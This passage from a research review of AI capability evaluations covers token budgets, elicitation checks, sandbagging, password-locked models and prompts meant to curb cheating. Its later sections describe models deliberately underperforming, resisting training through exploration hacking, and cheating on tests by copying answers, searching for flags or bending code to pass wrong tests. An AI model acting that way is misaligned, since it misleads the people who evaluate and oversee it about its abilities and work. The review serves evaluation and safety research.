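| The Last Ones | 1 simulated network attack with 32 steps | not given | 100 million | not given |

Where the typical budget is a range, the gain is measured from the upper end of that range. The two large gains varied widely, with margins of about 11 and 10 points.

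The July post *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%, without specifying whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. This result appears to contradict the top two rows only because the starting points differ. Most of the gain came between 1 million tokens and the upper end of the typical range, so an evaluator who stops at 1 million misses it.

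The TerminalBench gain in the table looks small partly because the token budget grew only 1.4-fold, from 7.3 to 10 million. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same calculation gives about 1 point, so that curve had flattened.

On HealthBench, all six models plateaued within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. McFadyen and colleagues caution that the scaffold or the grading could also have caused the plateau.

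The researchers scored generously, counting a run as a success if any of up to 999 submitted answers was correct. In only half the runs, they told the model whether each answer was right. Repeated submission added between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25 points with feedback and 9 without. Such feedback is realistic when a model writes code or exploits, but rarely when it answers expert questions. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

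They also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. At the largest budgets, ten attempts scored higher than one by an average of 28 points on HealthBench, 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, 6 on TerminalBench and 3 on each of the other two. The HealthBench gain is useful only to someone who can recognise the best of ten medical answers.

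On the three benchmarks that involve tools, splitting the token budget across attempts helped only near the cap, where each attempt still had at least half a million tokens. The benefit was also smaller in newer models, and three of the most recent ones did worse on FrontierMath with ten attempts than with one. *Sample More, Reflect Less* found that repeated attempts beat self-revision in small models when both used the same number of tokens, but this may not hold for frontier agents. An evaluator testing a new model on long tasks should make sure each attempt has enough tokens before adding more attempts.

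### Why a low cap hides the longest tasks and the newest progress

The number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. AISI found this by plotting the fewest tokens used in any successful run against human working time for each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person one minute, and millions on a task that takes an hour. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend.

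A cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. If a one-hour task takes 2 million tokens and an eight-hour task takes 16 million, a cap of 2.5 million lets the model finish the first but not the second. About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks (roughly six) needed at least 10 million tokens. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

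The token budget has a large effect on time horizons. For frontier models on AISI's hacking tasks, the estimated horizon rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. AISI sets its horizons at an 80% success rate instead of METR's usual 50%. How evaluators score cheating can also change a horizon, as METR's two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

Low caps also favour older models in comparisons. Suppose an older model scores 30% with 1 million tokens and 34% with 50 million, while a newer one scores 40% and 65%. The newer model leads by 10 points at the low cap and by 31 at the high one, because the older model gained little from the extra tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested stopped improving early, while the later ones generally kept improving.

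The budget therefore affects how fast AI appears to progress. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend in hacking horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. According to The Decoder's report on the study, the horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and every 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

The pattern is not universal. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, finds that the maximum useful budget grows over time but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. McFadyen and colleagues found that, once models began to succeed, newer ones gained more per tenfold increase in tokens on the hacking tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but they found little such trend on the other three benchmarks they analysed. AISI also found that newer models did worse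 than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### Finding a sufficient budget

The most direct method is to run a pilot with a generous cap, record when each run first succeeds, and plot the score at every smaller budget. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat when its growth at the cap is below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured as

(score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

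A model that scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 62% with 10 million is still gaining about 6.6 points per tenfold increase in tokens (2 / log₁₀ 2), so its 62% is a lower bound on what it can score. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a 2-point difference could easily be luck, so the evaluator needs repeated runs to tell whether the score is still rising.

The evaluator should also check why failed runs ended, because raising the token cap would do little for a model that keeps submitting the same answer. In the runs without feedback, 34% of TerminalBench attempts ran out of tokens. On the other four non-cyber benchmarks, 8% or fewer did, and nearly all runs stopped because the model kept repeating its answer.

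A curve of score against budget taken from long runs may not match the results of separate runs at each budget. As METR points out, an agent told it has a day to work may use a different strategy from one told it has a week. Telling the model its budget improves elicitation, but the evaluator then has to run each budget separately.

Sometimes the success rate is still rising at the largest token budget an evaluator can afford. For these cases, AISI and Irregular suggest looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at small budgets because almost no attempts succeed, and it rises again at large ones because failing attempts run for longer. Suppose 100 attempts produce 2 successes for $40 at a low cap, 30 for $300 at a medium one, and 40 for $1,000 at a high one. The costs per success are then $20, $10 and $25. An employer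 would choose the medium cap, but a security agency would still want the high one because a determined attacker may pay $25 for a success. AISI is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which would require evaluators to check that more compute no longer lets the model solve harder tasks.

### What evaluations cost

A single run is often affordable, but repeating it for many models and setups soon becomes expensive. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, hacking attempts cost about $10 on average, and each cost less than $60. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would then cost about $3,550 per model. According to Hugging Face, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models once on nine benchmarks. Eight runs of each combination would cost about $320,000.

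Spending more does not guarantee a higher score. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 to test scored 40%, while another that cost $171 scored 42%. The two used different models and scaffolds, so the comparison is weak evidence of how either model's score changes with spending, but it does show that cost is a poor guide to how well an evaluator has elicited a model's capabilities.

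Evaluators can save money by making fewer attempts where the result is already clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, published in August 2026, describes optstop, a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57–97% without affecting the score estimates, though it would save less in an evaluation with few planned repeats. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a model with a 1% chance per attempt will fail all of its first ten attempts 90% of the time. An evaluator who wants pass@k still needs at least k attempts at every task.

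### Success at great expense

One objection to large budgets is that success at extreme expense is weak evidence of practical usefulness. Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the trend in task length doesn't account for cost. If costs grow faster than task length, the most capable agents become less competitive with people even as they complete longer tasks.

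Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that longer tasks take more tokens, just as they take people more hours, so the cost should be compared with what a person would charge. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, or $2,000 at a hypothetical $100 an hour. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 per attempt. Even if only one attempt in ten succeeded, each success would cost at most about $800 on average.

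AISI's horizons suggest that the token budget agents need rises faster than the length of the work. A cap of 2.5 million tokens gives a 2-hour horizon, or 1.25 million tokens per hour of human work. A cap of 50 million gives a 14-hour horizon, or about 3.6 million tokens per hour. Agents therefore need nearly three times as many tokens per human hour to reach the longer horizon, although those tokens may still be cheap compared with a person's wages.

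The cost of a given capability also falls over time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* put the decline at 5–10 times a year, but warned that it might slow and that benchmarks may exaggerate it. At that rate, a $60 run would cost $6–12 a year later, so a result that only a well-funded group can afford today may soon be affordable for many others.

The objection is strongest when the score is meant to predict ordinary use. An employer who will spend $2 on a task learns little from a success that cost $60. METR describes a measure that suits this purpose, the expenditure horizon. It is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person given the same amount of money. Unlike a score at one fixed budget, it requires the agent's whole capability curve and a matching curve for people.

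## Checking whether the model could have done better

A low score can mean that the model cannot do the tasks or that the evaluator failed to bring the ability out. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does well with the prompt it receives, and possesses it if it does well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself. In a test of translating French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French-English dictionary into the prompt is not.

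A model that legitimately scores high has the capability being tested, but a model that scores low may also have it if nobody found the right prompt. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats results as lower bounds on capability. Evaluators cannot directly measure how far a model's true capability exceeds its score, but several checks can show whether the gap is likely to be large.

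### Removing refusals

When a model refuses a task, we learn almost nothing about whether it could do it. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 tasks and solves 8 of the other 40. Its score is 8%, but it might be able to solve anywhere from 8% to 68% of the tasks, and repeating the same runs would not narrow that range. Refusals are most common on tasks involving weapons or hacking, where a low score is most likely to falsely reassure people.

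Rewording the prompt removes some refusals. A more thorough remedy is to test a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Redwood Research expects this training to remove any reluctance that appears across many dangerous tasks, because the training will include some of those tasks. Reluctance limited to a few tasks could remain after the training.

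### Checking an ordinary low score

The most direct check is to have a second team try to beat the score with the same model and budget but without the first team's prompts. If the first team reports 40% on 100 tasks and the second reaches 60%, the first score was too low. A result of 45% would be inconclusive, because the difference between two independent scores of about 40% has a standard error of 7 points.

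If the second team also fails, the check is more useful the more the two teams' methods differed. Teams that use the same scaffold and have read the same papers will probably miss the same things. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites an observation by the evaluation company Apollo Research that models that fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed with a better setup. The second team should therefore change the tools and scaffold as well as the prompt wording.

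A capability curve that is still rising at the largest budget shows that the model could have done better with more tokens. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the model could not have done better, because it rules out only a shortage of tokens. A model that refuses every task, or never calls its tools correctly, also has a flat curve.

Failures on easy tasks, which METR lists as a warning sign, help to catch such faults. Redwood Research would also treat odd patterns, such as success on hard tasks and failure on easy ones, as a possible sign of deliberate underperformance. But this only works when people know roughly how hard each task should be for a model. Nobody has good expectations for some unusual abilities, such as a model altering its own internal activity to fool a detector.

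METR advises running a familiar reference model through the procedure, which can expose faults in the tools and the grading. A new model may still fail in a way that the reference model didn't.

The last check is to compare the published results with what users and other evaluators achieve once they have had time to work with the model. An evaluator who records how far later results exceeded earlier claims can use that record to set a safety margin for the next model. The margin may need to be large, since the hacking horizons AISI measured rose sevenfold with a larger token budget.

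### When the model may be holding back

These checks work best when the model is trying to succeed. A model that deliberately underperforms on a test (sandbagging) could mislead a second team as easily as the first. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that current frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back during training when they have enough information about their situation. The models did so more often when they discovered this information in their environment than when the prompt included it. Developers could also train a model to hide its abilities from auditors, which Greenblatt and colleagues compare to Volkswagen's concealment of its cars' emissions.

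One possible test for sandbagging comes from neuropsychology, where clinicians use it to catch patients who feign memory loss. A person who knows nothing will get about 25% on a test with four options per question. Someone who scores far below that must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. On 100 questions, the standard error of a guesser's score is about 4 points, so bad luck is very unlikely to explain a score of 10%.

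Models may not underperform in this way. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small models told to do badly tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer. A model that always picks option B will score close to 25% if the correct answers are spread evenly, so it will look like it is guessing.

### Password-locked models

Few natural cases of hidden ability are available for study, so researchers create artificial ones. A password-locked model shows an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Greenblatt and colleagues made and tested such models as follows:

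1. They chose a strong model and a weak one. For programming, these were a Deepseek model with 7 billion parameters and Pythia-1B, which has about 1 billion.
2. They collected good answers to prompts that contained the password, and answers from the weak model to prompts that did not.
3. They fine-tuned the strong model on both sets, so that it learned to answer well with the password and to imitate the weak model without it.
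4. They measured its score with and without the password, which gave a ceiling and a floor.
5. They tried to recover the ability without using the password.

The result can be expressed as the share of the gap that the elicitation closes:

(score after elicitation − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If a locked model scores 20% without the password and 65% with it, and elicitation raises the 20% to 56%, then elicitation has recovered 36 of the 45 hidden percentage points, or 80%. We can't calculate this for an ordinary model, because nobody knows the highest score it could reach.

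Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations worked very well. For long answers, as in programming and mathematics, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from than a whole worked solution. Fine-tuning on one subject often recovered performance in others too, even when each had its own password.

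The quality of the demonstrations mattered. Demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama 7B's own level but often left them well below their full ability. An evaluator who fine-tunes a new model on an older model's answers may therefore still underestimate the new model.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the correct ones more likely. This method needs a way to recognise correct answers but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the programming ability but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B. Pythia almost never solves such problems, so there were few correct answers to reinforce.

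### Comparing elicitation methods

*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), used locked models to compare a wider range of methods. It included a tougher lock, circuit-breaking, which changes the model's internal activity as well as its answers when the password is missing. It tested the models on programming problems and multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction.

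Fine-tuning was the most effective method overall. Few-shot prompting (putting worked examples in the prompt) and prefilling (writing the opening words of the model's answer) were moderately effective. Both could recover the hidden knowledge on the multiple-choice questions, and combining methods helped. Activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, was ineffective. On the programming problems, only fine-tuning recovered the abilities of the circuit-broken models. One successful version was anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

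In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) reused the locked Mistral models from that study and got a different ranking. "Base" and "instruct" are the versions of Mistral before and after training to follow instructions.

| Accuracy after elicitation | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
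|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five worked examples | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Training selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |
| Adding random noise to the model | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

On the password-locked models, prefilling and worked examples beat ordinary fine-tuning by a wide margin. The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning had too few demonstrations. It had only four in the main experiments of Niyigaba and colleagues. If it had similarly few here, that was far short of the few hundred that multiple-choice questions needed in the 2024 study. The results of full fine-tuning also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points across five trials on the first model.

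The fifth row shows the paper's own method. It finds the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) whose connections to related heads weaken most when the model underperforms, and trains replacements for their output. It was usually more consistent than ordinary fine-tuning and scored highest in the table on both instruct models, though it led worked examples by less than a point on the password-locked one.

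Niyigaba and colleagues also tested unlocked models that they had prompted to underperform. On a general-knowledge test, worked examples raised Qwen3-32B from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B from 24% to 16%. Full fine-tuning brought both to between 63% and 69% on average. An evaluator who tried only worked examples would have badly underestimated Mistral-24B, so it's worth trying several methods and using the development set to choose among them.

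The noise method comes from *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2025). It makes small random changes to a model, which may disrupt its underperformance before they damage its underlying ability, so a rise in the score would be a warning sign. The bottom row of the table shows that the method can fail completely.

### When elicitation sets an upper bound

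Redwood Research asks when a score after fine-tuning can serve as an upper bound on what a model will do in use. Its argument needs three assumptions:

- If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
- The training penalises underperformance.
- The training removes the behaviour that it penalises.

The first assumption can fail when the model holds back on only some tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model sandbags only on a task about colluding with other models, and that task is in the test half, the training tasks contain no sandbagging to correct.

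*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and a second team had to identify those two. One of them, Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking tasks, and fine-tuning it on other tasks did not raise its hacking score. After the game, the researchers fine-tuned it on a single demonstration of a hacking task, and its score rose by about 35 points.

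Whether the second assumption holds depends on the demonstrations. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* argues that fine-tuning guarantees performance only up to the level of the demonstrations, or the level at which the model can imitate them if that is lower. Suppose an evaluator trains a model on grandmasters' chess games. If the model still plays worse than a grandmaster, it probably could not play at grandmaster level before the training. But if it plays like a grandmaster, it may have been capable of much better, since the training did not penalise it for playing only as well as the demonstrations.

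Human demonstrations can also teach a model the wrong approach. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained to work like a person might do worse than one that uses its own methods.

Reinforcement learning avoids the need for demonstrations, but it depends more on the third assumption because it can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. If the model never attempts the successful strategy, training cannot reinforce it. When a model deliberately avoids that strategy, this is called "exploration hacking".

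Jang and colleagues showed that a model can resist training in this way. They trained Qwen3-14B to write subtly faulty code whenever a task imported Inspect, AISI's evaluation software. The model passed about 65% of test cases without the trigger and about 20% with it. Reinforcement learning recovered much of the ability in a lightly trained version but almost none in a more heavily trained one.

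Whether reinforcement learning raised a model's accuracy depended more on which strategy the model followed than on how strictly it followed that strategy. On multiple-choice biology questions, one version chose wrong answers 95% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 25% to over 50%. Another version chose the shortest answer 80% of the time, and its accuracy did not change with training.

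Fine-tuning on demonstrations worked where reinforcement learning had failed. About 100 training steps on good solutions from a much smaller model restored even the heavily trained coding model to its normal level. This supports Redwood Research's proposal to start with some demonstrations from people or a trusted model and then continue with reinforcement learning. Supervisors can also suggest strategies and check that the model carries them out competently.

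### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning can also overstate what the model could already do. In the auditing game, the password raised Oak's hacking score by only 13 points, while training on a single demonstration raised it by about 35. Similar training raised the score of one of the honest models on difficult science questions by 10 points. Most models became almost unbeatable at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration.

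This hardly matters if the purpose is to estimate the most someone could do with a model they can fine-tune, since that person could teach the model too. But a rise in the score is poor evidence that the model was sandbagging. The second team in the game classified only one of the five models correctly when it could not train them, and two when it could. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers focus on removing underperformance, whatever its cause, because this proved easier than detecting sandbagging.

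In the auditing game, training against refusals brought refusals close to zero but did not raise the sandbagging models' scores, so it could not replace demonstrations of the task. This training had worked in *The Elicitation Game*, but Taylor and colleagues note that earlier studies often used training examples much closer to the test questions.

### From "we could not elicit it" to "it is absent"

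How much a failed attempt shows depends on how often the method would have succeeded if the ability were there. Let p be the probability, before testing, that the model has the ability, and f the chance that elicitation finds an ability that is present. After a failed attempt, the probability that the model has the ability anyway is

p(1 − f) / (1 − pf)

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a hidden ability. If a method that finds 90% of hidden abilities fails to elicit it, that chance falls to about 4%. If the method finds only half of them, the chance falls to about 18%. A second, independent attempt with the weaker method would lower it to about 10%, but an attempt that misses the same abilities as the first would leave it at 18%. Failing to elicit an ability is therefore good evidence that the model lacks it only when the evaluator has reason to think that the method finds most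 hidden abilities.

Tests on locked models are the main source of estimates for f, but critics object that these models poorly represent natural sandbagging. Researchers deliberately built in the underperformance, often as a simple rule triggered by a password. A model that sandbags for its own reasons might decide case by case, and might adapt when someone tries to train the behaviour away. Greenblatt and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues both list this as a limitation of their work.

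Redwood Research replies that the case for fine-tuning does not depend much on how the underperformance arose. A model that holds back for any reason does worse on the training examples, and learning not to hold back is simple enough that it should take few examples. If fine-tuning works on several kinds of artificial sandbagging, that supports the general argument and makes it less important to reproduce natural sandbagging exactly.

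The evidence so far mostly favours this reply. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations of the tested task has recovered abilities from models that imitate weaker ones and from models that reason privately about when to fail. But the mechanism makes some difference. Greenblatt and colleagues needed two to four times as much data to unlock very small models when they trained them with the lock from the start instead of adding it later.

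The reply is weakest for abilities that people cannot demonstrate. Researchers can build a locked model only if they can observe the ability they are hiding, so these experiments cannot show whether elicitation would recover an ability that nobody has observed. If a model surpassed human experts, demonstrations would also be scarce, and the evaluator would have to rely on reinforcement learning, which the model may be able to resist.

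### Why outside evaluators often cannot fine-tune

Fine-tuning a model requires either a copy of it or a service through which the developer runs the training. Developers have reason to refuse both, since a copy could leak and even a little training can remove a model's safeguards. Outside evaluators therefore often work with the finished product, whose safety training makes dangerous abilities harder to bring out by prompting.

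*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information about it and little time. It proposes three levels of access, from sending prompts with minimal information to examining the model's internals with comprehensive information. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.

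An evaluator who can only prompt a model can show that it has a dangerous ability, but has much weaker grounds for concluding that it lacks one. As a compromise, the developer can fine-tune the model on demonstrations that the evaluator supplies, though the evaluator then has to trust that the developer did it properly.

Permission to train a model also helps little without enough time. The second team in the auditing game had 80 working hours in the phase that allowed fine-tuning. It did not manage to set up training for tasks that involve tools, so it never ran the test that would have exposed Oak.

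## When instructions to try everything lead to cheating

An evaluator who cannot fine-tune a model has to bring out its abilities mostly through the prompt. Asking the model to keep trying and vary its approach often helps, but it can also change which methods the model treats as allowed. No prompt lists every rule of a task, so the model has to infer the rest from the wording. If the prompt stresses the result and leaves out the method, the model may reasonably conclude that any method will do.

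METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run on its ReAct scaffold. It then said it believes that scaffold prompts and task wording affect cheating. Other researchers have tested this idea by giving models the same tasks with different prompts.

### Three instructions for one task

Suppose a model is working on the billing program that rounds each line of an invoice too early. It can run the project's own tests as it works, and a neighbouring folder contains a file with the expected totals. The prompt's only rule is not to change the tests. The evaluator wants the model to try harder, so they add a line to the prompt.

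Telling the model to "try several approaches within the rules" gives it a reason to check the rounding, then the tax calculation, then the currency conversion. This widens the search among permitted solutions, but it depends on the prompt having adequate rules. If the only rule is not to change the tests, a model can copy the totals from the neighbouring folder without breaking it.

The instruction "Keep going until the tests pass" makes the grader's result the condition for stopping. This is harmless when the tests are correct and the model can fix the code. But if a test expects a wrong result, no honest fix will pass it. The model must either disobey the instruction by stopping or write code that returns whatever the test expects. The instruction therefore encourages honest persistence only until the model runs out of honest ideas, after which it encourages cheating.

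The instruction "Maximise the score by any means" makes the score the goal from the start and arguably cancels the rule about the tests. A model that copies the totals is doing what the evaluator asked. The copying is still cheating in the sense that the result doesn't measure programming ability, but it reveals little about the model's honesty.

Invented results for all 100 projects show why the pass rate is a poor guide to which line to use:

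| Line added to the prompt | Pass rate | Passed by cheating | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 4% | 58% |
| "Try several approaches within the rules" | 66% | 3% | 63% |
| "Keep going until the tests pass" | 70% | 11% | 59% |
| "Maximise the score by any means" | 80% | 32% | 48% |

Every line raises the pass rate, and the worst line raises it most. The solve rate falls in the bottom row because a model that has found the answers can pass without attempting the repair.

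### Where the boundary lies

The easiest check is whether the prompt states the rule the model broke. If it does, the model disobeyed an instruction, but the evaluator may have to reject the result even if the prompt states no such rule. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, counts some behavior as cheating even when the prompt doesn't explicitly forbid it, and does not try to establish whether the model understood what the task implied. This standard makes sense for deciding whether a score is valid, because a copied answer inflates the score whatever the model understood, but it would be unfair for judging whether the model can follow instructions.

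If no rule covers a shortcut, the evaluator can ask whether the task's author would accept the solution after reading the transcript. The billing task's author would accept a repair based on the programming language's public documentation but reject a program that returns stored totals. Authors may disagree about less obvious cases, so it's best to settle them before the test, when nobody knows which model would benefit.

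Evaluators can also ask whether the skill shown would carry over to a real case. A model that finds the published solution to an old hacking competition hasn't shown that it can break into a particular company's server, because nobody has published a solution for that. Reading up on a general type of attack does carry over, because a real attacker would do the same.

Whether a skill carries over to real use and whether the task author would accept how the model used it can have different answers. A model that tricks a stranger into installing malicious code during a test has shown a skill that carries over to real attacks, but no task author would accept what it did. The first question determines what the score means, and the second determines whether the model should have done this at all.

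### One set of hacking tasks under three prompts

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the security company Dreadnode, reports the largest experiment on anti-cheating prompts. It tested 22 models from seven providers on 23 medium-difficulty hacking challenges from Cybench. Each model attempted each challenge once under each of three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. The models could search the web, and each run lasted at most 30 minutes or 1,000 steps.

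The baseline prompt had no instructions about cheating. The standard prompt added three sentences, beginning "You must solve this challenge legitimately by analyzing and exploiting the actual vulnerability". The other two forbade looking for the flag in the test's files and settings, and searching the internet for the solution. The severe prompt replaced these with a longer list of forbidden actions, a statement that the evaluation was monitored, and a threat of automatic failure even if the flag was correct.

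| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a cheating attempt | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Share of passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |

The standard column leaves out one model, Grok 4.20, which mostly stopped without attempting the tasks.

The 33.0% is weak evidence of disobedience, because at baseline the models could use web search without restriction. Of the 167 baseline runs with a cheating attempt, 161 involved searching for published solutions or flags, which no instruction had forbidden. These searches still inflated the scores, since finding a published solution is not the skill the challenges are meant to test. But much of the drop to 18.6% may be due to models obeying a rule once they had one. The later columns are better evidence of disobedience. In seven cases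 under the severe prompt, the model mentioned the rule before breaking it.

Under the permissive baseline prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 challenges but cheated on 11 of those. Under the standard prompt, which adds three sentences, it passed 20, all without cheating. An evaluator who ran only the baseline and counted the cheated runs as failures would have reported a solve rate of 35% instead of 87%. The baseline prompt under-elicited the model's capabilities because the model cheated on challenges when it could have solved most of them honestly.

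Other models responded much less. Qwen3 Coder Next attempted to cheat on 17% of the tasks under every prompt, and Grok 4.20 still did so on 43% under the severe one. Eight models had at least one cheated pass under the severe prompt. The type of cheating also shifted. Runs that involved web search fell from 161 to 25, while runs in which the model searched its own test environment for the answer rose from 15 at baseline to 29, then fell to 20. Seven models searched their environment under the severe prompt but not at baseline. These are small numbers from single runs, so they are only weak evidence that forbidding one shortcut pushes models towards another.

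*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a blog summary that shares the paper's title, reports that the prompts backfired on four models and made them cheat more. The paper doesn't support this. Under the severe prompt, 19 models attempted to cheat on fewer tasks than at baseline, three on the same number and none on more. Under the standard prompt, the largest rise was in Gemini 3 Flash, from 7 tasks to 16. However, its sessions were also unusually long, and the rise is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks by chance.

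A more important limit for this question is that none of the study's three prompts urges the model to try everything. The prompts differ in how strongly they forbid cheating, so the results show that adding rules reduces cheating, but not how much an instruction to persist would increase it.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

The effect of "keep going until the tests pass" should be strongest when a test is wrong. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates this situation by altering the tests in two programming benchmarks so that they contradict the written task descriptions. In one case, a function should return 2 according to the description, but the altered test passes only if it returns 3. Any program that passes must violate the description, so the pass rate is also the cheating rate.

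They tried four prompts on the simpler benchmark, all of which forbade changing the tests:

- The loosest asked the model to follow the specification and pass all tests.
- The next left out the words about passing all tests.
- A stricter one asked the model to point out flawed tests, and added that a correct program mattered more than passing them.
- The strictest told the model to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw, and not bend the code to pass.

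GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, cheated on more than 85% of the tasks with either of the two loosest prompts. The strictest prompt lowered the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. The prompt made no statistically significant difference to their scores on the original, solvable tasks.

Removing the demand to pass all tests therefore did not solve the problem. A model that can see a test will probably treat passing it as part of the task, even if the prompt doesn't say so. Telling the model what to do when it could not both pass the tests and follow the description did help. The high cheating rate under the loosest prompt is also hard to call disobedience, because no program could meet both of that prompt's demands.

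Wording mattered less on the harder benchmark, which uses real software projects. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks with a strict prompt and 66% with a looser one, while Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% and 55%, respectively. For some models, it worked better to let them end the run by reporting an error in the task. When Zhong and colleagues did this, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

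They also measured the effect of letting the model submit again after a failure, which is an ordinary way to encourage persistence. Averaged over all the models, repeated submissions with feedback raised the pass rate on the solvable tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the impossible ones from 33% to 38%. This is a tradeoff for evaluators, because the extra attempts brought out some honest ability but also gave models more opportunities to cheat when their honest attempts kept failing.

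Cheating rates on impossible tasks do not carry over directly to an ordinary benchmark, where the model can usually succeed honestly. They are more useful for choosing between prompts, and they are a reason to check that every task has a solution before telling a model not to give up.

### A clearer rule or a threat

METR found in 2025 that models cheated in 0.7% of runs on its general tasks but in over 30% on a set of research engineering tasks, according to Kouremetis and colleagues. The task can therefore affect how often models cheat at least as much as the prompt does. In one of the research engineering tasks, the model must speed up a training script while leaving the trained model almost unchanged. The score depends on the running time, so a model can score very well by skipping the training and obtaining the expected result in some other way.

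A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, repeated this task with o3. A second language model judged that o3 cheated in all ten runs. The participant then added a sentence telling o3 not to copy the reference model and to train its own, but this made no difference. With a different sentence, "Any attempt on cheating will result in disqualification", o3 cheated in only three of ten runs.

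A drop from ten to three is unlikely to be luck, but the result comes from one model on one task with one automatic judge. It also seems to conflict with *ImpossibleBench*, where a clearer instruction worked without any threat, possibly because the strict prompt gave the model an acceptable way to fail. The clarification in the BlueDot experiment ruled out a shortcut but left the model with the same demand for the fastest possible time. Dreadnode's severe prompt combined a longer list of rules, monitoring and a threat, so its results don't show which of these mattered.

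### Reasoning makes the problem worse

Prompts act on tendencies that training has already produced. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings where an unintended action earns a high score. Five did not involve coding. In one, the model records sales on the last day of the quarter and can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In another, it has to summarise several articles, but one is missing and a loose automatic check will accept an invented summary.

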